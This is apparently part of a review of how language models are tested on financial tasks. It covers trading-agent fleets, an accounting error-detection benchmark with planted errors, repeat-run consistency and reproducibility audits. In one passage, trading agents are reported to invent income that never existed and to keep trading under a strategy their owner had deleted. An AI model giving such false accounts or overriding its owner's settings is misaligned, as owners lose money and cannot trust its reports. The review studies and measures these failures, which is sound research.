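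**Herding.** On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in DX Terminal Pro bought the same coin, FEET, within one hour. The agents' portfolios also became more alike over the three weeks, as expected, since they all used the same model and saw the same market. The rush into FEET is much better evidence of herding than the count of 3,878 "sell cascades", because Barton and colleagues define a cascade as at least ten agents selling within ten minutes, and the whole fleet made roughly 100 trades and other actions every ten minutes. A bank that gave many clients the same model could face the same problem.

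**Invented facts.** The share of trades involving fabrication fell from 13.3% to 6.1% during DX Terminal Pro's three weeks. When agents chose to watch rather than trade, the rate stayed between 41% and 54%. Barton and colleagues don't define fabrication in this paper, so these rates can't be compared with the hallucination rates in other studies. Their examples from DXAP are clearer. Some agents reported income from funding payments, which the paper-trading system never made. Another agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

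**Position sizes.** The DXAP agents did not take smaller positions when prices swung more, as a careful trader would. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the coin's price had varied over the previous day. The most volatile group was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest, yet the median leverage was 5.0 in all six. The median return fell from −0.11% in the calmest group to −0.98% in the most volatile.

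The system liquidated 205 of the 6,400 positions, but these caused 74% of gross losses. Agents that followed price trends with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum held about 11% of the positions and had 128 of the liquidations. They had about 18% of their positions liquidated, compared with about 1.4% for other agents. Asking a model to calculate how far the price was from liquidation did not help. Agents that stated the distance had 5.8% of their positions liquidated, compared with 1.2% for those that did not, probably because the more aggressive agents were more likely to mention it.

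A mechanical rule for when to sell worked better than the agents' own judgment. In a replay, Barton and colleagues closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. This improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the fleet profitable.

### What the fleets lost and why

Only 16.2% of the agents in DX Terminal Pro finished with a profit, and the median agent ended with 49% of its starting money. Every trade carried a 2.3% fee, so an agent that bought a coin with all its money and sold it at the same price would lose half its money after doing this 15 times. Yet owners withdrew 92% of all the money deposited. The 49% and 92% figures could both be right if large accounts lost much less than small ones, or if many owners withdrew money that their agents had never traded, but the paper does not explain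 the difference.

DXAP's agents lost $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July, most of it in paper-trading accounts. Without fees, they would still have lost $148,000. Trading only real money would have led to larger losses, because the paper accounts filled every order at the current price and liquidated positions later than the exchange would.

Over four days in August, 41% of the fleet's completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Four days is too short to establish a general difference. The agents also bet on rising prices more often than the people did, so the market's direction could explain some of the gap. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may leave out traders who lost everything and quit.

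Barton and colleagues conclude that settings, menus and order rules determine an agent's behaviour more than the model's reasoning does. Their best evidence comes from a list that showed agents only the three coins that had risen most. Agents bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, although the two were otherwise similar. The evidence on slider settings is weaker, because customers who choose a high-risk setting may also write more aggressive strategies. Almost all the agents in each fleet used the same model, so it isn't possible to tell from the record how much a different model would have changed their behaviour.

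In a separate replay, the laboratory gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models 416 situations saved from live use. Their decisions were equally good on average, but running Claude cost $203.61 and running Qwen3.7-Plus cost $8.25. In a related test that required a trade, Claude changed its choice between repeated runs in 35% of cases and the Qwen models did so in 90 to 95%. The coins that the models picked in that test did no better than random ones, which makes the tie in the replay less meaningful. A test can't show which model is best if none of them can do the task, but the result still gives a buyer a good reason not to pay about 25 times as much.

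None of the models in LiveTradeBench, LiveOption or the two fleets is a FinGPT model, and nearly all are general models without financial tuning. The laboratory has since tuned its own model on 41,203 of DXAP's decision rounds. It reports an improvement from 119 to 96 on its own test, where lower is better. No outsider has checked that result, and Barton and colleagues do not claim that the tuned model makes money.

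### Financial work other than trading

ThinkAdvisor reports that trading firms use language models to process news, hedge funds use them to draft memos, and big banks use them to detect fraud, while people still approve trades with real money. The report is evidence that financial firms have adopted these models, but it doesn't establish how accurate the systems are or whether the firms chose open-weight or proprietary models.

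Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, measures how accurately ten language models forecast company earnings. It gives the models company filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts of earnings calls and economic data, and allows up to ten web searches. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT predicted the direction correctly 68% of the time, the best result so far. But American companies beat analysts' forecasts more often than they miss them, so a program that always predicted a beat could also score well above 50%. Intelligent Alpha also runs a fund that relies on language models, so it has a stake in the result.

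## Whether the tests are valid and the results can be repeated

An evaluation with no conflict of interest can still measure the wrong thing, and a sound one can give a different result when someone repeats it. Several recent studies check the tests for both problems.

### Planted errors in FinVerBench

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts agree with each other. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, built a test of this skill and found that much of the result depended on how the test presented the accounts.

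Panda started with the annual accounts of 43 large American companies. A program picked one figure in a set of accounts and raised or lowered it by a fixed percentage, usually between 0.5% and 20%. Some changes broke a sum within one statement. Others broke a link between two statements (net income, for example, has to match in the income statement and the cash flow statement) or a link with the previous year. The program produced 1,942 altered sets of accounts alongside the 43 originals.

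Fourteen models then judged a sample of 105 sets, 62 of them altered. A simple program that checked 15 accounting rules judged the same sample.

| Model | Kind | Altered accounts flagged (%) | Unaltered accounts wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Proprietary | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 50 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 66 | 51 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open-weight | 94 | 74 |
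| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 100 | 95 |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-checking program | | 52 | 0 |

Seven of the fourteen models, five proprietary and two open-weight, flagged every set of accounts as containing an error. Their accuracy was 59% because 59% of the sets in the sample had been altered. They would have scored 100% on a sample of only altered accounts.

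The instructions probably caused many of the false alarms. One item on their checklist was to check whether cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory add up to total current assets. They often don't in the simplified accounts that the models received. For Cisco, these three assets came to $18.2 billion and the total was $35.0 billion, because the accounts left out other current assets such as prepaid expenses. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the model had correctly calculated a real difference that had an innocent explanation, so a calculator would not have helped.

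Panda wrote a second version of the instructions, which warns models that the visible items may be incomplete, but has not yet used it to compare the models. The checklist can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax M2.5 also flagged everything under two simpler prompts.

### Rounding and hidden figures

The altered figures also contained an accidental clue, because their decimals stood out in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. For example, raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave the odd decimals as its reason for suspecting an error. When Panda rounded the altered figures to whole millions, Claude found 49 of the 62 errors instead of all 62, still with no false alarms. Qwen3-235B's detection rate fell from 94% to 84%, and Llama 4 Maverick's did not change.

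Another fault made some errors impossible to find. In 119 of the 1,942 altered sets, the program had changed a figure that did not appear in the text shown to the models. A model that answered "no error" would have been correct about the text it was given but scored as wrong. Panda relabelled these cases as lacking enough information and left them out of the scores.

That correction may not go far enough. Even when a wrong figure is visible, the rest of the accounts may not contradict it. Cisco's three visible items already fall $16.8 billion short of the total, so a small change to inventory would leave a shortfall that looks no more suspicious. The rule-checking program caught only 2 of the 16 errors in the sample that affected sums within a statement. A model that finds the others may be using the decimals, a comparison with the previous year or its memory of the company's real accounts.

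Panda therefore does not rank the models. All fourteen were tested on the version with the decimal clue, but only three have results for the rounded version. The models also ran under different conditions; for example, the GPT-5 models ran through OpenAI's coding tool at a medium reasoning setting, while most of the open-weight models ran through a hosting company. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on unaltered accounts, but that result covers only 43 companies, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. Panda has no ties to any of the developers, but used Claude to help with the code, analysis and writing.

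### Trading decisions in AlphaForgeBench

Panda ran each model once, in most cases at a "temperature" of 0, and treated the output as repeatable. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. If the model gives word i a score sᵢ and the temperature is T, then

P(word i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / sum of exp(sⱼ/T) over all words j

Suppose a model's only possible outputs are "buy" and "sell", with scores of 2.0 and 1.8. The model outputs "buy" about 57% of the time at a temperature of 0.7 and about 73% of the time at 0.2. At 0, it should always output "buy".

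*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) had six models trade bitcoin on daily data for 2025. Each day, the model saw the last 30 days of prices and some technical indicators, and answered "buy", "hold" or "sell". Each model went through the year five times at temperature 0 and five times at 0.7, with everything else fixed.

| Model | Kind | Agreement at temperature 0 (%) | Agreement at temperature 0.7 (%) | Days when the five runs differed, temperature 0 (%) |
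|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Proprietary | 88 | 88 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Proprietary | 85 | 81 | Not given |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | 84 | 68 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Proprietary | 78 | 79 | 66 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Proprietary | 77 | 73 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Proprietary | 61 | 59 | 96 |

The paper also gives 88% as GPT-5.2's average agreement between pairs of runs, but that can't be right. On a day when the five runs differ, at most four of them agree, so at most 6 of the 10 pairs match. GPT-5.2's runs differed on 40% of days, so its average pairwise agreement can't exceed 84%. The published figures fit a different measure that gives higher values, the share of the five runs that made each day's most common choice.

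Even random choices can look consistent by that measure. Claude answered "hold" about 75% of the time. Five agents that held at random on 75% of days, and otherwise bought or sold with equal probability, would score about 76%, close to Claude's 78%. Some disagreements are harmless, since "buy" and "hold" mean the same thing to an agent that is already fully invested, but one missed "sell" can keep an agent in a falling market for weeks. Claude's five runs at temperature 0 had returns ranging from about +10% to −30%, and GPT-5.2's from about +5% to −20%. In Wang's rta-bench-1, runs that differed only in their seed ended about 5 points apart.

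Zhang and colleagues call all six models closed-source, but DeepSeek V3.2 is open-weight. They tested it through DeepSeek's own service, so the result doesn't show how a downloaded copy would behave.

To make results more repeatable, one study had the model write its trading rules as a computer program, which makes the same trades every time it runs. Across 270 requests, average results were almost the same at both temperature settings. However, this test measures how well a model designs a strategy rather than how well it makes daily decisions.

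### Repeated answers on other financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) had five models answer questions about the annual reports of three banks, write database queries and summarise information for clients. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in all. These are the shares of identical outputs at temperature 0.

| Model | Kind | Questions on reports (%) | Database queries (%) | Client summaries (%) |
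|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open-weight | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Granite 3 8B | Open-weight | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium | Proprietary | 56 | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open-weight | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Two outputs counted as identical only if every character matched, so some of the differences may be trivial. The rates are also imprecise because they come from only 16 runs. A model with 16 identical outputs could have a true rate as low as 81%, and GPT-OSS-120B's true rate, measured at 12.5%, could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%.

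The paper concludes that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters suit regulated work and that much larger ones do not. Five models are too few to establish this, since they differ in much more than size. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models they recommend. The paper also claims that its results show consistent behaviour across providers, but no model ran on both local software and IBM's cloud service. Qwen ran only on the former and the other four only on the latter.

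Model size also complicates the comparison in *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), in which models examined simulated data and decided whether returns were predictable. On 20 samples with no real pattern, all three runs of a model agreed 80% of the time for Opus, 85% for Sol and 70% for Terra, which are proprietary, and 45% for the open-weight Qwen3-32B. When the data contained a weak pattern, Qwen's agreement fell to 15% (3 of 20 samples), below the 25% expected from three coin tosses, while the others stayed at 70% or above. This is a good reason not to rely on a single run of Qwen3-32B for this task, but a larger open-weight model might do much better.

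Other studies found very stable results. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and only about 4% of the total variance came from differences between repeats. *QuantEval* (2026) ran three proprietary models three times at temperature 0.7. Their scores on questions and reasoning had standard deviations below 0.5 points, and the share of their trading programs that ran successfully varied by less than 2.6 points. On the Japanese exams in *JFinBench*, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.4 to 2.3 points for all twelve models, nine of them open-weight.

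Stable scores and unstable answers are compatible. Suppose a test has 300 questions, and a model answers 60 of them as if by tossing a coin and the rest the same way every time. The standard deviation of its score is

√(60 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 300 = 0.013, or 1.3 points

The lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out, so a benchmark can rank models reliably even though a user who asks one of those 60 questions twice has an even chance of getting one right answer and one wrong one. Trading errors don't cancel in the same way, because each decision changes the starting position for the next.

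Repeating a test exactly also doesn't show how much its wording affects the scores. *FinReasoning* (2026) compares scores from an LLM judge under an original and a reworded prompt. The scores changed by up to 4.4 points, and Gemini 3 Pro replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in first place on explaining errors. The larger differences remained, with Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1-7B still at least 27 points behind the general model Qwen3-8B.

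The same results show that the gap between proprietary and open-weight models depends heavily on how the models are labelled. *FinReasoning* lists GLM-4.6 and Kimi-K2 as closed-source, although their developers released the weights. Under these labels, the best proprietary model leads the best open-weight one by 19 points at explaining errors under the original prompt. Moving GLM-4.6 to the open-weight group cuts the lead to 6.5 points.

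Even if each model were perfectly consistent, researchers would still not know which one to believe. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the numbers that different models produced from the same accounting and finance texts, and found that the choice of model can change a study's conclusions.

### What trading papers leave out

To repeat a trading study, researchers need to know when the agent received its information, when and how often it traded, and what the trades cost. Yao and Zheng's *Beyond Agent Architecture* (2026) coded thirty trading studies for these details. According to Qu and Chen's summary, the studies described their agents' design far more clearly than the timing, turnover and costs of their trades. Qu and Chen also cite an audit by Xia and colleagues of 77 studies, in which only 1 of the 19 main trading experiments gave an explicit model of trading costs.

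In a larger audit, *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) fixed the list of 91 papers, the coding rules and five predictions before reading any of the papers, which made it harder to adjust the rules to get a striking result. Of the 75 papers with a trading test, 51% deducted no trading costs, and only 9% estimated costs from market data. The median test covered 12 months, and a quarter covered six months or less. Missing costs matter most for agents that trade heavily, such as the four most active models in KTD-Fin.

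Only 9% of the papers reported a result adjusted for the number of attempts. If a researcher runs independent tests of 20 useless strategies and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false success is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). More papers than expected reported a number of trials, but most of these figures were for repeat runs of one strategy, not the number of strategies tried. Five papers included trading costs, a control for leaked information and a count of trials.

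Zhang also predicted that papers whose tests were short or left out costs would report higher Sharpe ratios, but found no such link. Only 13 papers stated a main Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, so the audit could easily have missed a real link.

Published code doesn't always supply the details a paper leaves out. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of 80 studies, lowered one system's reproducibility grade because its official repository held only an outline of the program and nothing that could run. Even code that runs may not be enough if the ranking depends on how the program fills orders. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) observes that studies of trading agents rarely check whether it does.

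### What downloaded weights change

A bank that downloads a model can keep the file and record its checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. Years later, it can use the checksum to show an auditor that it is running the same model. Khatchadourian and Franco note that regulators may ask a bank to reproduce a decision long after making it.

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. In March 2026, Panda requested a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated March 2025. Google had redirected that name to a later version in June 2025 and scheduled the preview for shutdown that December, so Panda could not treat the run as a test of the original. The run also failed on 40 of 108 requests. Panda requested "GPT-4.1" through an intermediary as well, but could not confirm which version answered. Software faults can also affect a hosted model's output. In September 2025, Anthropic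 reported that one had caused random anomalies in Claude's output.

FinGPT's developers did not record which version of GPT-4 they used in their early comparison with FinGPT, so nobody could repeat their test exactly even if OpenAI still offered every version from 2023. Li and colleagues dated their tests, but finding out why GPT-4's entity score fell so far between them would require the original models. The FinGPT half of these comparisons is easier to repeat because anyone can still download the adapters and the Llama 2 base model.

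Having the weights does not guarantee identical answers, however. A server usually processes several requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two words have almost equal scores, a difference this small can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then change too. Khatchadourian and Franco cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0. The lab also wrote software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. A bank that runs its own model can install such software, but a customer of a hosted service depends on the provider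 to install it.

Different hosts may also run different versions of the same open weights. Panda tested a compressed copy of Llama 4 Maverick, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. Compression halves the memory needed but rounds the parameters, so the original, which Panda did not test, might score differently. Hosts also differ in reliability. One service failed on 89% of Panda's requests to DeepSeek R1, and another completed them all. In Spörer's study, Kimi K2.6, when reached through an intermediary, answered questions that its developer's own service had blocked. *JFinBench* limited such differences by fixing the host for every open-weight model, using the developer's own service for all but one.

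To make a test of an open-weight model repeatable, testers have to record the compression, software, hardware and batch size along with the weights. Testers of a proprietary model usually can't learn most of these.

### The main evaluations compared

In the table below, "while served" means that outsiders can repeat the proprietary runs only while the owner offers the same version. Two benchmarks not listed, RealFin and the one by Kuang and colleagues, also include a FinGPT model.

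| Evaluation | Who ran it | Are its questions public? | Can outsiders rerun its proprietary results? | Does it include FinGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT's sentiment table | FinGPT's developers | Datasets yes, exact test rows no | No, GPT-4 version not named | Yes |
| BloombergGPT's tests | Bloomberg | Only some of the datasets | No, model never released | No |
| PIXIU | FinMA's developers | Yes | In part, some GPT-4 scores copied | No |
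| Re-test of July 2025 | Outside researchers | Yes | No, GPT-4 scores copied | Yes |
| Open FinLLM Leaderboard | A team that includes FinGPT and FinMA developers | Yes | While served | Not in the published table |
| Bisharat and Hean's sentiment test | Outside researchers | Yes | While served | No |
| FinFIRST | Ant Group and a partner | Yes | While served | No |
| Financial Touchstone | A university researcher, with one contestant as main judge | Yes | While served | No |
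| Finance Agent | Vals AI, a commercial tester | A small sample | Only on the sample | No |
| Alpha Arena | Nof1, a trading start-up | No fixed questions | No, live market | No |
| FinVerBench | A researcher with no ties to developers | Yes | While served, one version already replaced | No |
| AlphaForgeBench | University researchers | Promised | While served | No |
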